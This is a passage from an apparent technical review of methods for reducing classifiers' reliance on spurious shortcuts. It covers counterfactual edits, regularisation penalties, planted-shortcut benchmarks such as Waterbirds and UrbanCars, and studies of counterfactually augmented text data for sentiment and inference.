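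Suppose that the core feature and the shortcut both equal 1 in the original. An exact counterfactual changes the shortcut to −1, and requiring equal scores forces the shortcut's weight to zero. If the edit also raises the core feature to 1.1, the requirement leaves the shortcut with 5% of the core feature's weight. If the edit instead changes the core feature to −1 and leaves the shortcut at 1, the requirement forces the core feature's weight to zero. Small editing errors therefore do limited damage, but wrongly accepting an edit that changes the core feature instead of the shortcut can stop the classifier from using the core feature.

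### An audited certificate

Alavi also gives a bound that applies to any classifier, including a deep network. If a valid edit preserves the label, the classifier can be wrong on the edited input only if it was wrong on the original or if the edit changed its prediction. Apart from sampling error, this gives

$$\text{error on edited inputs} \le \text{error on originals} + \frac{\Gamma}{1-\bar\delta},$$

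where $\Gamma$ is the share of accepted edits that change the prediction. The quantity $\bar\delta$ is an upper limit on the false-accept rate, which comes from an audit that must label a random sample of accepted edits without error. Dividing by $1-\bar\delta$ corrects for the possibility that false accepts make the classifier look more stable than it is. With several types of edit, the bound uses the worst one.

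The sampling allowances can be large. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 2% of 1,000 test pictures, 1.5% of 1,000 background swaps change its prediction, and none of 50 audited swaps is a false accept. The observed rates add up to only 3.5%, but at 95% confidence the upper bound on the error on swapped pictures is about 13%. Most of the difference comes from the allowances for the two samples of 1,000.

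The certificate held in all 200 simulated repetitions, but it assumes that the valid edits which pass the check are representative of all inputs. If a checker accepted edits only for inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, the classifier could be wrong on every accepted edit while the bound stayed low. The certificate also does not cover shortcuts that no edit changes, combinations of several edits, or groups in which a shortcut is always reversed.

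### Correlated shortcuts and learned features

The additive rule requires the shortcuts to be independent within each class, but real shortcuts often occur together, as open sea and a visible horizon do. In the extreme case, A and B always agree, and both are right 95% of the time. The training data then determine only the sum of their weights, 2.94, and a weak L2 penalty splits it equally. Covering A moves the whole 2.94 onto B, and the score of inputs with only B reversed falls from 2.20 to −0.75. The classifier now relies more on B than before, which cannot happen in Alavi's logistic model because the weights of uncovered shortcuts stay fixed there.

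The rule also gives each feature the same influence in every input. A deep network might use the background only when the bird is small or blurred, and a single number for the background's strength would not describe this.

These linear models also take the features as given, whereas a deep network has to learn its features from pixels or words. If an easy shortcut predicts most of the labels, a network may never learn a good representation of the bird. Retraining only its final layer on edited pictures would then help little, because the learned features would contain little information about the bird. A real edit may also change more than one feature. Pasting a bird onto a new background can alter the sharpness of its outline or the lighting around it, and the network may learn to use these differences as well.

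## Experiments with planted shortcuts

A planted shortcut is one that researchers build into a dataset. They decide how often it agrees with the label, and they can change it in any example without changing the correct answer. This lets them measure a classifier's reliance on the shortcut exactly. In these experiments, remedies mostly worked when researchers specified the shortcut, through an exact edit or a penalty set by hand. The remedies were much less reliable without that information.

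### Weight penalties on synthetic features

Hong and colleagues started with data for which they knew every true weight. Their target was

$$Y = 4C_1 - 0.5C_2 + U_1 + 2U_2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are known concepts, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are unknown concepts, and all four are independent with variance 1. They added one shortcut, $S$, built in three different ways, and replaced it with random noise at test time. They then trained linear models with a penalty strength of 0.001.

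| What $S$ depends on | Formula for $S$ | Penalties that removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | $1.5C_1 - 0.5C_2$ | L1, L2, EYE, causal effect |
| Mainly unknown concepts | $-0.5C_2 + U_1 + 2U_2$ | Causal effect only |
| The label | $Y$ + noise | Causal effect only |

The known-concepts case is easy because L1 and L2 do not penalise the known concepts, which already contain everything in $S$. In the unknown-concepts case, the target exactly equals $4C_1 + S$. With standardised inputs, the L1 penalty is 1 + 2 = 3 for using $U_1$ and $U_2$ but only 2.29 for using $S$, so all the weight moves to the shortcut, as Hong and colleagues observed. L2 splits the weight, and a similar calculation implies that the shortcut carries about 49% of the signal it shares with the unknown concepts.

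The failure in the label case is harder to explain. $S$ contains noise, so only the concepts fit the target exactly. A fully trained linear model at this penalty strength would give $S$ a coefficient of exactly 0 under L1 and about 0.005 under L2, yet Hong and colleagues found heavy reliance on $S$ under both. Most likely, training had not finished. Because $S$ has a correlation of 0.98 with the target, a model trained by gradient descent starts using it almost immediately but separates it from the concepts about 87 times more slowly. If so, the reliance on $S$ results from stopping early and is weak evidence of which solution the penalties favour.

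Causal effect regularisation passed all three tests, but Hong and colleagues had set the estimated effects by hand, to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature. They did this to study the penalty separately from the problem of estimating effects. The result is still close to an oracle's, since anyone who knew enough to choose those numbers could have deleted the shortcut instead.

Another test varied the correlation between the shortcut and an unknown concept. The table gives the mean squared error on test data for four of the six correlations. All the models fitted the training data almost perfectly.

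| Correlation of $S$ with $U$ | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the penalties work less well as this correlation rises. That is true of L2 and EYE, which do worse than no penalty at correlations of 0.15 and above, but L1 removes the shortcut completely at correlations up to 0.33.

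The paper also describes the shortcut in this test as containing random noise, which cannot be right. A model that used a noisy shortcut could not fit a noiseless target this closely, so the shortcut must have been an almost exact combination of the concepts. Many different sets of weights then fit equally well, so the results in the "no penalty" column depend partly on the initial weights.

### The same penalties in a small neural network

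Hong and colleagues repeated the three cases with a neural network whose first layer had ten neurons, and penalised only that layer. They could no longer read the shortcut's weight directly, so they varied $S$ and measured how much the output changed. L1, L2 and EYE now failed even when the shortcut depended only on known concepts. Hong and colleagues suggest that depth weakens the penalties, and advise engineers to prefer simpler models.

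One possible mechanism is rescaling. In a ReLU network, dividing the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the L2 penalty on the first layer by a factor of 100. If removing a shortcut would worsen the fit even slightly, training can shrink the penalty this way until keeping the shortcut gives a lower total loss than removing it.

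Rescaling does not explain the failure in the easy case, where $S$ is an exact combination of $C_1$ and $C_2$. A neuron's weight on $S$ can move to those two inputs without changing the neuron's output on any training example. This always lowers the L1 or L2 penalty, so the best network at any given scale would ignore $S$.

Either training stopped before reaching that solution, or the penalty never applied to the shortcut. Hong and colleagues assign two columns of first-layer weights to known concepts and two to unknown concepts, but they do not say how they treat the fifth column, which belongs to $S$. Longer training and a penalty on every layer would help distinguish between these explanations. For now, the experiment is weak evidence that depth itself is the problem.

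### Digits, sentences and hospital stays

In the same study, Hong and colleagues then planted shortcuts in real data. In their version of Colored MNIST, the classifier had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in every training image and was reversed in every test image. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Because the colours are reversed, a classifier that uses only colour has a test AUC of 0.

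Raising the penalty strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC by nearly 0.9. The model's known concepts made this large gain much easier to achieve, because they came from a network trained on digits with random colours and so already identified the digit without using colour. The penalty only had to make the model rely more on those concepts.

Even then, the shortcut remained. L1, L2 and EYE pushed the weights on unknown concepts towards zero, but the weights on the colour features continued to vary. Hong and colleagues suggest that the AUC stayed high because the known concepts were enough for such a simple task.

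On MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Negation words were associated with contradiction in training and with entailment at test. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the weight on the negation features but also lowered the AUC, the over-regularisation the paper warns about. The known concepts again came from a network trained on balanced data, but here they do not seem to have been enough on their own.

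The last dataset came from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and the task was to predict how long patients stay in intensive care. Hong and colleagues generated ten shortcuts from the length of stay and randomised them at test. The penalties had difficulty removing these shortcuts, which were highly correlated with the outcome. The researchers classed the 12 variables whose correlation with length of stay exceeded 0.1 as "known concepts" and the other 7 as unknown. This is a problem with the design because a strong shortcut would also exceed that threshold, so the label "known" did not reflect any causal knowledge here.

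Across the datasets, very weak penalties left the shortcut in place and very strong ones destroyed the model's ability to predict. Hong and colleagues recommend testing a range of strengths. But their curves came from test data in which the shortcut had changed, so an engineer without such data could not choose a strength this way.

### Regularisation and interpolation on Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues found that the effect of regularisation on Waterbirds depends on the training objective. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for ordinary training and for group-robust training, which minimises the worst group's loss and requires group labels. It adds early stopping to the L2 results quoted earlier.

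| | Ordinary training | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Like the strong L2 penalty, early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training image. This helps under group-robust training, because a network that fits every image has almost no training loss in any group, so the worst-group loss can barely be reduced further. In both cases, the L2 penalty left some training error without favouring birds over backgrounds, and the objective determined which images had that error.

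Wald and colleagues found a similar dependence for an invariance penalty. They passed the Waterbirds images through a fixed, pretrained network, converted its 512 outputs into 50 to 2,500 random features, and trained a linear classifier on those. The penalty targeted the gap between backgrounds in the false negative rate (the share of waterbirds the classifier misses). They compared a penalty strength of 5 with no penalty and repeated each experiment 25 times.

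With few random features, the penalty narrowed the gap. At about 1,000 features, the classifier began to fit the training set perfectly, and from that point on the penalty was ineffective. The test is fairly clean because the images, the pretrained network and the penalty stayed the same while the number of random features changed.

Wald and colleagues also tried a version of their two-stage algorithm, with the two backgrounds as the environments. Adding the penalty in the second stage reduced the gap by only 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. Unlike the algorithm in their theorem, this version used the same training images in both stages, which may have weakened it.

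### Fixing one shortcut and strengthening another

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to test whether a remedy shifts reliance from one shortcut to another. The task is to classify cars as urban or country by body type. Each image contains two shortcuts, the background and an accompanying object such as a fire hydrant or a farm animal. Each shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of training images.

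Li and colleagues reported that an ordinarily trained classifier reached 97.6% accuracy on pictures that follow the training pattern. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background conflicted with the label, 11.2 points when only the object did, and 69.2 points when both did. The drop is smaller when only one shortcut conflicts with the label because the other still supports the right answer.

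Several remedies reduced the gap for one shortcut but widened it for the other. Some train a first network, treat its mistakes as a sign of the shortcut, and give the images it misclassified more weight in a second round of training. Which shortcut these methods fixed depended on how long the first network had trained. Methods that used labels for only one of the two shortcuts also tended to increase reliance on the other.

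Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and found the same pattern with Just Train Twice, a reweighting method of this kind. The table shows how much accuracy changes, in percentage points, relative to pictures that follow the training pattern.

| | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 |
| Just Train Twice | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 |
| Exact edits to both shortcuts | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 |

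Just Train Twice nearly closed the background gap and greatly improved results when both shortcuts conflict, but the object gap grew by about six points. That increase is a little over two standard errors, from only three runs. This would be weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with what Li and colleagues found.

Li and colleagues also studied a naturally occurring shortcut. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, many pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Their test set, ImageNet-W, adds a similar watermark to ordinary ImageNet pictures. The watermark lowered the accuracy of nearly every modern vision model they tried and made the models more likely to predict "carton". Augmentation aimed at texture or background reduced reliance on those cues but did not remove reliance on the watermark.

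### All sixteen ways to cover four shortcuts

Alavi tested the theory of partial coverage more thoroughly by planting four shortcuts in photographs of cats and dogs: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each agreed with the label in 95% of training images. Alavi trained five standard image networks from scratch for each of the 16 possible sets of covered shortcuts, and tested each network on all 16 combinations of reversed shortcuts.

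Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on data like the training set and 0% in the worst group. Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the maximum of about 73% that the network could reach from the animals alone. However, it lowered accuracy by roughly a quarter on pictures where the shortcuts still held.

Remedies that rely on rare groups work poorly with these four shortcuts. If the shortcuts vary independently, the expected number of training images with all four reversed is $8{,}000 \times 0.05^4 = 0.05$. The training set therefore probably contains no example of the hardest case, and reweighting cannot add one. Group-robust training reached only 34.4% accuracy in the worst group.

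Adding one shortcut to the covered set changed accuracy significantly in 72.5% of the 512 comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes were in the direction the linear theory predicts. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when the newly covered shortcut had supported the right answer and another shortcut opposed it. These cases accounted for 95% of the significant decreases. The linear theory described a deep network surprisingly well, but the planted shortcuts were independent by design, as the theory assumes.

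In groups where the edits already covered every reversed shortcut, covering another lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, mostly when Alavi covered the last remaining shortcut. This contradicted the prediction that it would make no difference to pictures in which the core feature is clear. Many of the cats and dogs are hard for the network to recognise, and it had been using the remaining shortcut to classify those pictures correctly.

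In a separate test with eight shortcuts, a network that learned to ignore the first four still relied on the other four. In groups where only those other four conflicted with the label, its accuracy was on average 42.4 points lower than with ordinary training.

The networks trained from scratch also had trouble representing the animals. When Alavi froze an ordinarily trained network and retrained only its last layer on edited pictures, worst-group accuracy reached only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% after full retraining on the same kind of edits. The frozen layers had apparently learned too little about cats and dogs for a retrained last layer to classify them well.

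### Two shortcuts in photographs

Alavi next ran a more realistic experiment, pasting birds onto land and water scenes, as in Waterbirds, and adding a semi-transparent watermark. The background agreed with the label in 95% of training images and the watermark in 90%. The network was pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy over five runs.

| Shortcuts covered | Only background reversed | Only watermark reversed | Worst group |
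|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | at least 93.4% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | at least 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Both | at least 98.2% | at least 98.2% | 98.2% |

Covering the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points in the group where only the watermark was wrong, and covering the watermark lowered it by 5.7 points in the group where only the background was wrong. These losses are small next to the gains of 27 and 19 points in the worst group. The pretrained network recognised birds more easily than cats and dogs, so losing a supporting shortcut reduced accuracy less. Retraining only the last layer reached 95.7% here, which suggests that the pretrained features already contained most of the information needed to recognise the birds.

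False accepts did much more harm when the edits covered only some of the shortcuts. Alavi made 5% of the edits false accepts by swapping the bird. When the edits covered only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% because the network began to rely on the watermark. The share of swapped-bird pictures it classified by the bird fell from 90% to 18%. If training continued until the network fit every training example, worst-group accuracy fell further, to 47.2%.

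The linear theory predicted that the network would tolerate false-accept rates of up to 10% with the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered. Both limits were too high. Alavi's later correction for unequal class sizes lowers them to 3% and 21%, which agree with where the curves break. But the failed predictions prompted the correction, so this agreement is weak support for it. In the cat and dog experiment, accuracy declined gradually as the false-accept rate rose, with no sharp threshold.

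Alavi also combined the two remedies in this experiment, adding to the edited pictures a penalty on differences between the network's outputs for the original and the edited copy. With both shortcuts covered and 10% false accepts, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 96.9% to 85.9%. When an edit has replaced the bird, penalising differences in output teaches the network to ignore the bird.

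Checking a small sample of edits prevented most of this damage. Alavi's full procedure, PEEL, tests each candidate edit for its effect on the network's score, audits 50 accepted examples and retrains on the edits that pass. In the audit, all 50 swapped birds were bad edits, so PEEL rejected that type. It then reached 98.2%, the same as covering both shortcuts from the start. Without the audit, it reached 85.6%. The audit was automatic and made no mistakes because it used the known construction of the images, whereas a human or a second model would make some.

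### Exact and generated edits

In the experiments with birds and cars, Alavi could replace one layer of a picture without changing the rest. Few real datasets allow this, so Alavi also tested edits from a generative image editor, using language and vision models to propose the edits and check the results. The table compares worst-group accuracy over three runs, or five runs for ordinary training and exact edits on the birds with two shortcuts. It includes the two hard versions of Spawrious, a benchmark in which the shortcut is the location shown in the picture.

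| | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with two shortcuts | 66.5% | 98.2% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | none available | 73.2% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | none available | 46.5% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | none available | 42.8% |

Generated edits improved on ordinary training on every dataset except CelebA, but on Waterbirds they achieved only about 30% of the gain from exact edits. On UrbanCars they achieved about 70%, with results ranging from 64.8% to 76.8% across the three runs.

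The main weakness was the editor, which usually left the true background type unchanged. A network trained on such pictures can still use the background to predict the label. An audit that checks only for damage to the bird would pass these edits, so engineers also need to check that the shortcut has changed.

Automatic checkers can miss damage to the object too. In a different system, Alavi trained a network to make edits that changed the classifier's predictions. It often painted over the object, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, still accepted 79–92% of those edits. Rewarding a network for changing predictions encourages edits that exploit the checker's mistakes. Worst-group accuracy improved by no more than the variation between runs.

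Results with the exact edits are best read as an upper limit, because the edits draw new backgrounds from the same categories that the benchmark's creators used, so training covers nearly the same changes as the test. In one set of runs, a language model examined the classifier's mistakes and generated PEEL's proposals, and worst-group accuracy was almost as high as with a hand-written list. But the language model chose from a library of the benchmarks' own operations, such as swapping the background. Alavi acknowledges that this tests whether the language model can select the right operation, not invent one.

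### Ordinary training choices

Despite the failures above, adjusting an ordinary training setting can reduce shortcut reliance. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that larger learning rates, which move the weights further at each training step, made networks more robust to spurious correlations across a range of datasets, architectures and optimisers. Large learning rates compared favourably with other training settings and explicit regularisers at producing networks that were both robust and easy to compress. The networks also made more use of invariant features.

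This is useful counter-evidence because changing the learning rate requires no shortcut labels or edits. It also raises a question about the baselines in other studies. In the standard comparisons, Alavi used one optimiser setting per benchmark for all methods, with a learning rate of 0.001, and did not tune the baselines. Ordinary training might have done better with a larger rate, which would reduce the apparent benefit of the edits. The gap on UrbanCars, from 20.0% to 94.1%, seems too large to vanish, but nobody has compared the edits with ordinary training at a larger rate.

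The choice of network also matters. On the birds with two shortcuts, ordinary training gave 54.7% worst-group accuracy with a small network pretrained on ImageNet and 85.4% with the largest CLIP image model that Alavi tried. Exact edits gave 97.1% to 99.4% across all six networks tested. Better pretraining therefore removed much of the problem, but every network still relied on at least one shortcut after ordinary training.

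A large learning rate and a better pretrained network both change which features are easy to learn, but neither indicates which feature will stop predicting the label. They should help most when the core feature is strong and the network would otherwise underuse it, and less when the core feature is noisy and less accurate than the shortcut.

### Differences between planted and natural shortcuts

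Researchers who plant a shortcut decide in advance which feature is the core. Alavi gives a short proof that this decision affects measured accuracy. When two features both predict the label, changing which one is the core reverses the correct label for every input on which they disagree. Any classifier's accuracies on those inputs under the two choices therefore add up to 100%. In Waterbirds, the researchers' choice of task determines which feature is the core. In hospital records, it may be unclear whether a feature reflects the disease or the way the hospital treats it.

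Planted shortcuts are also unusually easy to separate from the core. A program can exactly replace a background, watermark or border because each occupies its own layer of the picture. The shortcut in CelebA, gender, is harder to separate because it affects the whole face. In one of Alavi's three runs, the direct edit to gender failed the audit, leaving only an edit to beards and an irrelevant one. In the other two, no edit passed, and the procedure returned the original classifier. The procedure averaged 42.8%, slightly below the 43.5% from the same retraining without edits.

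Researchers also choose how many shortcuts to plant and how strong to make them, and they usually make them independent of one another. Natural shortcuts may be numerous and correlated, and their strength may vary from one picture to the next. The linear theory's accuracy on four independent shortcuts is therefore weak evidence of how well it would predict the side effects of an edit in ordinary photographs.

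A planted benchmark also doesn't measure reliance on shortcuts that nobody planted. The birds in Waterbirds come from real photographs, and their pose, lighting or sharpness might correlate with species. Pasting them onto new scenes leaves those correlations intact. A classifier could reach 94% accuracy in every planted group and still fail on pictures from a different photographer. Researchers used ImageNet as a standard test for years before anyone noticed the watermark on its carton images, and Li and colleagues could measure reliance on the watermark only after they had found it.

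## Studies of counterfactual text

Alavi could replace one layer of a bird picture without changing the rest, but text has no such layers. To turn a negative film review into a positive one, a person or a language model must decide which words express the opinion and rewrite the review. Researchers soon disagreed about whether training on such rewrites makes classifiers more robust. The early experiments, from 2019 to 2022, used language models that are small by current standards, and their results varied with the model, the amount of data and the test set.

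### Edits by crowd workers

The dispute began when Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton published *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They paid crowd workers to edit IMDb film reviews so that the sentiment label flipped, while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. One worker changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8, and another put quotation marks around "realistic" to suggest sarcasm. The training set contained 1,707 original reviews and one revised version of each.

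The table shows percentage accuracy on original and revised test reviews. The linear classifier is a support vector machine that uses word frequencies, and BERT is the pretrained language model mentioned earlier.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original, 1,700 revised | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
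| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 revised | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The linear classifier trained only on original reviews did little better than chance on revised ones. It had learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. Editors left such words in place, so the words no longer predict the label in the combined data.

In the last row, most originals have no edited partner. The linear classifier's accuracy on revised reviews fell from 87.3% to 76.2%, and the accuracy of a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as separate evidence, fell from 91.2% to 48.4%. These drops are consistent with the earlier analysis of partial editing.

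The same pool of workers wrote the revised training and test reviews under the same instructions, so a classifier could do well on the revised test reviews by learning the editors' habits. BERT could distinguish revised from original reviews with 77.3% accuracy, so the editors did leave recognisable traces. Results on other kinds of text are therefore better evidence. On Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, training on original and revised reviews together beat training on the same number of original reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons.

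Those test sets contained unequal numbers of positive and negative examples. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, balanced them. For the four types of classifier tested in both studies, the average gain fell from 8.5 points to 4.7. All 12 differences were still positive, so the benefit for sentiment looks real but smaller than it first seemed.

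The first study also covered natural language inference, the task used in MultiNLI, which is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). Workers edited one sentence and kept the other fixed. They produced 6,664 edited pairs from about 1,700 pairs in SNLI, a standard inference dataset.

BERT scored 64.6% on pairs with an edited premise when trained on 8,300 pairs from the combined data, compared with 44.6% when trained on 8,300 original pairs. Its accuracy rose by only 3.5 points on pairs with an edited hypothesis, and fell from 77.8% to 73.5% on unedited SNLI pairs. All these test pairs came from SNLI or from edits of it.

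SNLI has a well-known shortcut: a classifier can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only hypotheses. On original test pairs, it scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 original pairs and 44.0% after training on the combined data. Always choosing the most common label scored 34.7%, so the edits had weakened the shortcut but not removed it.

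### Did the editors find the core features?

The follow-up study tested whether the edited words were core features. In a linear model, measurement noise on a core feature shifts weight to a correlated shortcut. For example, if every variance in the follow-up's simplest model is 1, adding noise of variance 1 to the core feature lowers its weight from 1 to 0.6 and raises the shortcut's weight from 0 to 0.2. Kaushik and colleagues therefore predicted that replacing edited words with random ones during training would hurt accuracy on new kinds of text, and that replacing unedited words might improve it.

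Replacing all the edited words lowered the linear classifier's accuracy on Yelp by 28.7 points, while replacing all the unedited words raised it by 1.5. BERT's accuracy fell by 31.4 points in the first case and 13.6 in the second. The edited words mattered more, even though they made up less than half of most reviews. But BERT's second loss suggests that the unedited words also contained useful information, or at least that BERT needs reasonably coherent text to learn from.

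The same test on inference is harder to interpret. BERT again lost more accuracy when random words replaced the words people had marked as relevant than when they replaced unmarked words. However, the researchers acknowledge that replacing the marked words usually destroyed more of the text, because they had kept only pairs with at least ten marked words.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether software could replace the human editors. They used four style-transfer systems, which rewrite text to change its sentiment, and added the rewritten reviews to the originals. Classifiers trained on human edits did better than those trained on automatic edits in every comparison. With the systems available at the time, adding automatic edits usually made classifiers worse than training on the originals alone. It improved them in only 8 of 48 comparisons, although Kaushik and colleagues write that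 it "often" did.

### Comparisons at equal size and cost

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, asked whether the edited inference pairs help on a different dataset. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on three sets:

- the 8,300 original and edited pairs from the first study
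- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, sampled five times
- the 1,700 original pairs that the workers had edited

They trained each model 20 times with varying settings and tested it on MultiNLI, whose sentences come from ten different sources.

Models trained on the edited data did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gain over the small set may come simply from the extra text. An edited pair repeats most of its original, so it adds less variety than another ordinary pair would. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

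Models trained on the edited and ordinary sets performed similarly on most of the diagnostic tests. The exception was a test that adds the words "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This leaves the correct label unchanged, but negation words often indicate contradiction in SNLI. Models trained on the edited set did worse on this test than models trained on either of the other sets, including the small one, so adding 6,600 counterfactuals apparently strengthened their reliance on the negation shortcut.

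Equal size is a fair comparison only if an edit costs as much as a new example. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this trade-off with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Workers changed up to four words of each question to reverse the answer, and other workers checked the results. This turned about 4,000 questions into 17,000. If an edit costs a fraction $r$ of a new question, a budget $b$ pays for

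$$C = \frac{b}{1+(c-1)\,r}$$

clusters, each with one original question and $c-1$ edits. With a budget of 1,500 and clusters of four, this gives 1,500 questions at $r = 1$, about 2,140 at $r = 0.6$ and 3,000 at $r = 1/3$.

At $r = 0.6$, the edited data made RoBERTa-large 9% more robust to small changes in questions and 4.5% better on questions from another dataset, although that second test set had only 260 questions, so the gain is about 12 questions. At $r = 1$, where an edit costs as much as a new question, the edited data were roughly as good as the same number of new questions. The advantage at lower costs therefore comes from having more data, not from each edit being more informative.

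The relative cost of editing a question and writing a new one is uncertain. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and guessed that a new one would cost $0.60, because they did not know what the BoolQ questions had cost. According to Joshi and He, a separate study of inference data found that edits and new examples cost about the same. If so, editing has no clear advantage as a source of training data, though it may still be useful where new examples are scarce.

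### Which words the editors changed

These results may be mixed because the editors covered too few core features. For example, the sentence "The two children are eating" follows from a premise about two children eating pizza. One editor makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking", and another by changing "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the classifier may learn to ignore numbers, as in the linear model of incomplete edits. Joshi and He tested for this effect on the two datasets of human edits.

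The counterfactual edits were sorted into types using grammatical rules. Lexical edits replace a few words with others of the same part of speech, and "resemantic" edits replace a short phrase. The other types are insertions, deletions, changes to a number or quantity, and the addition or removal of a negation.

They trained RoBERTa on 700 original inference pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. An aligned test uses the type of edit seen in training, and an unaligned test uses another type. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over five runs, with aligned tests in bold.

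| Trained on | Lexical | Insertion | Resemantic | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | **79.7** | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | **79.3** | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | **75.3** | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on lexical edits or insertions improved accuracy by more than 4 points on the same type of edit but usually lowered it on others. The largest loss was 14 points, when a model trained on insertions was tested on negation. Across all the training sets, 11 of the 15 results on types of edit not used in training were worse than those from training on ordinary pairs. Resemantic edits transferred best, probably because replacing a phrase can include many smaller changes, but they did slightly worse than ordinary pairs on their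 own type.

On BoolQ, by contrast, 10 of 12 unaligned results were better than those from training without edits, although some of the gains were within the noise. Training on lexical edits raised accuracy on resemantic edits from 69.0% to 80.8%. Only training on negation edits lowered accuracy on any other type, by 2 to 3 points.

The different shares of edits in the training data may explain the difference. In the inference experiment, half the training examples were edits. In the BoolQ experiment, a model trained only on edits did no better than random guessing, so Joshi and He kept 8,744 ordinary questions and added 683 edits. The ordinary questions would still have taught the model about core features that the edits did not change. But they also preserve shortcuts, so a small share of edits is safer but less effective at removing them.

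### More types and more data

Joshi and He next varied the number of edit types while keeping the training set at 1,400 pairs, starting with insertions and adding one type at a time. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose with the number of types, which supports the idea that coverage matters. However, insertions alone were a poor starting point and some of the added types may simply be better, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety.

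They then increased the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 training examples, the edited inference data gave better accuracy on MultiNLI than ordinary pairs. Beyond that, the benefit of edits levelled off and ordinary pairs gave better accuracy. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues, with 8,300 pairs, found no advantage. New ordinary pairs keep adding core features, whereas more edits by the same method mostly repeat the same changes.

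For BoolQ, accuracy on questions from another dataset fell as the number of edits grew. Joshi and He suspect that the model overfitted to the few edit types available. Their result seems to conflict with the gains that Khashabi and colleagues reported with a different mix of questions and budgets.

Better pretraining also reduced the value of edits. On MultiNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with the edited inference data and 59.7% with ordinary pairs, a difference within the noise. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edited data and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. A stronger model may already recognise most of the features that the edits reveal, in which case the edits' failure to cover other features would hurt it more. This pattern is plausible, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

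### Edits that strengthen shortcuts

Joshi and He also found why the edited data had done badly on negation. Among SNLI pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, contradiction was already the most common label, and the edited data raised its share further. Adding "no" or "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, and in the first study's list of edits, "no" is among the words that workers most often inserted when turning entailment into contradiction.

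Classifiers trained on edits did much worse than those trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. On the test that adds "and false is not true", their accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for ordinary pairs. On real MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, it was 55.7%, compared with 63.3%.

Edits also strengthened the association between entailment and word overlap. Among pairs where more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, entailment was more common in the edited data than in the originals. It is unknown whether this made classifiers rely more on overlap. Models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the non-entailment part of HANS, a test set built to expose this shortcut, and those scores are too low for a useful comparison.

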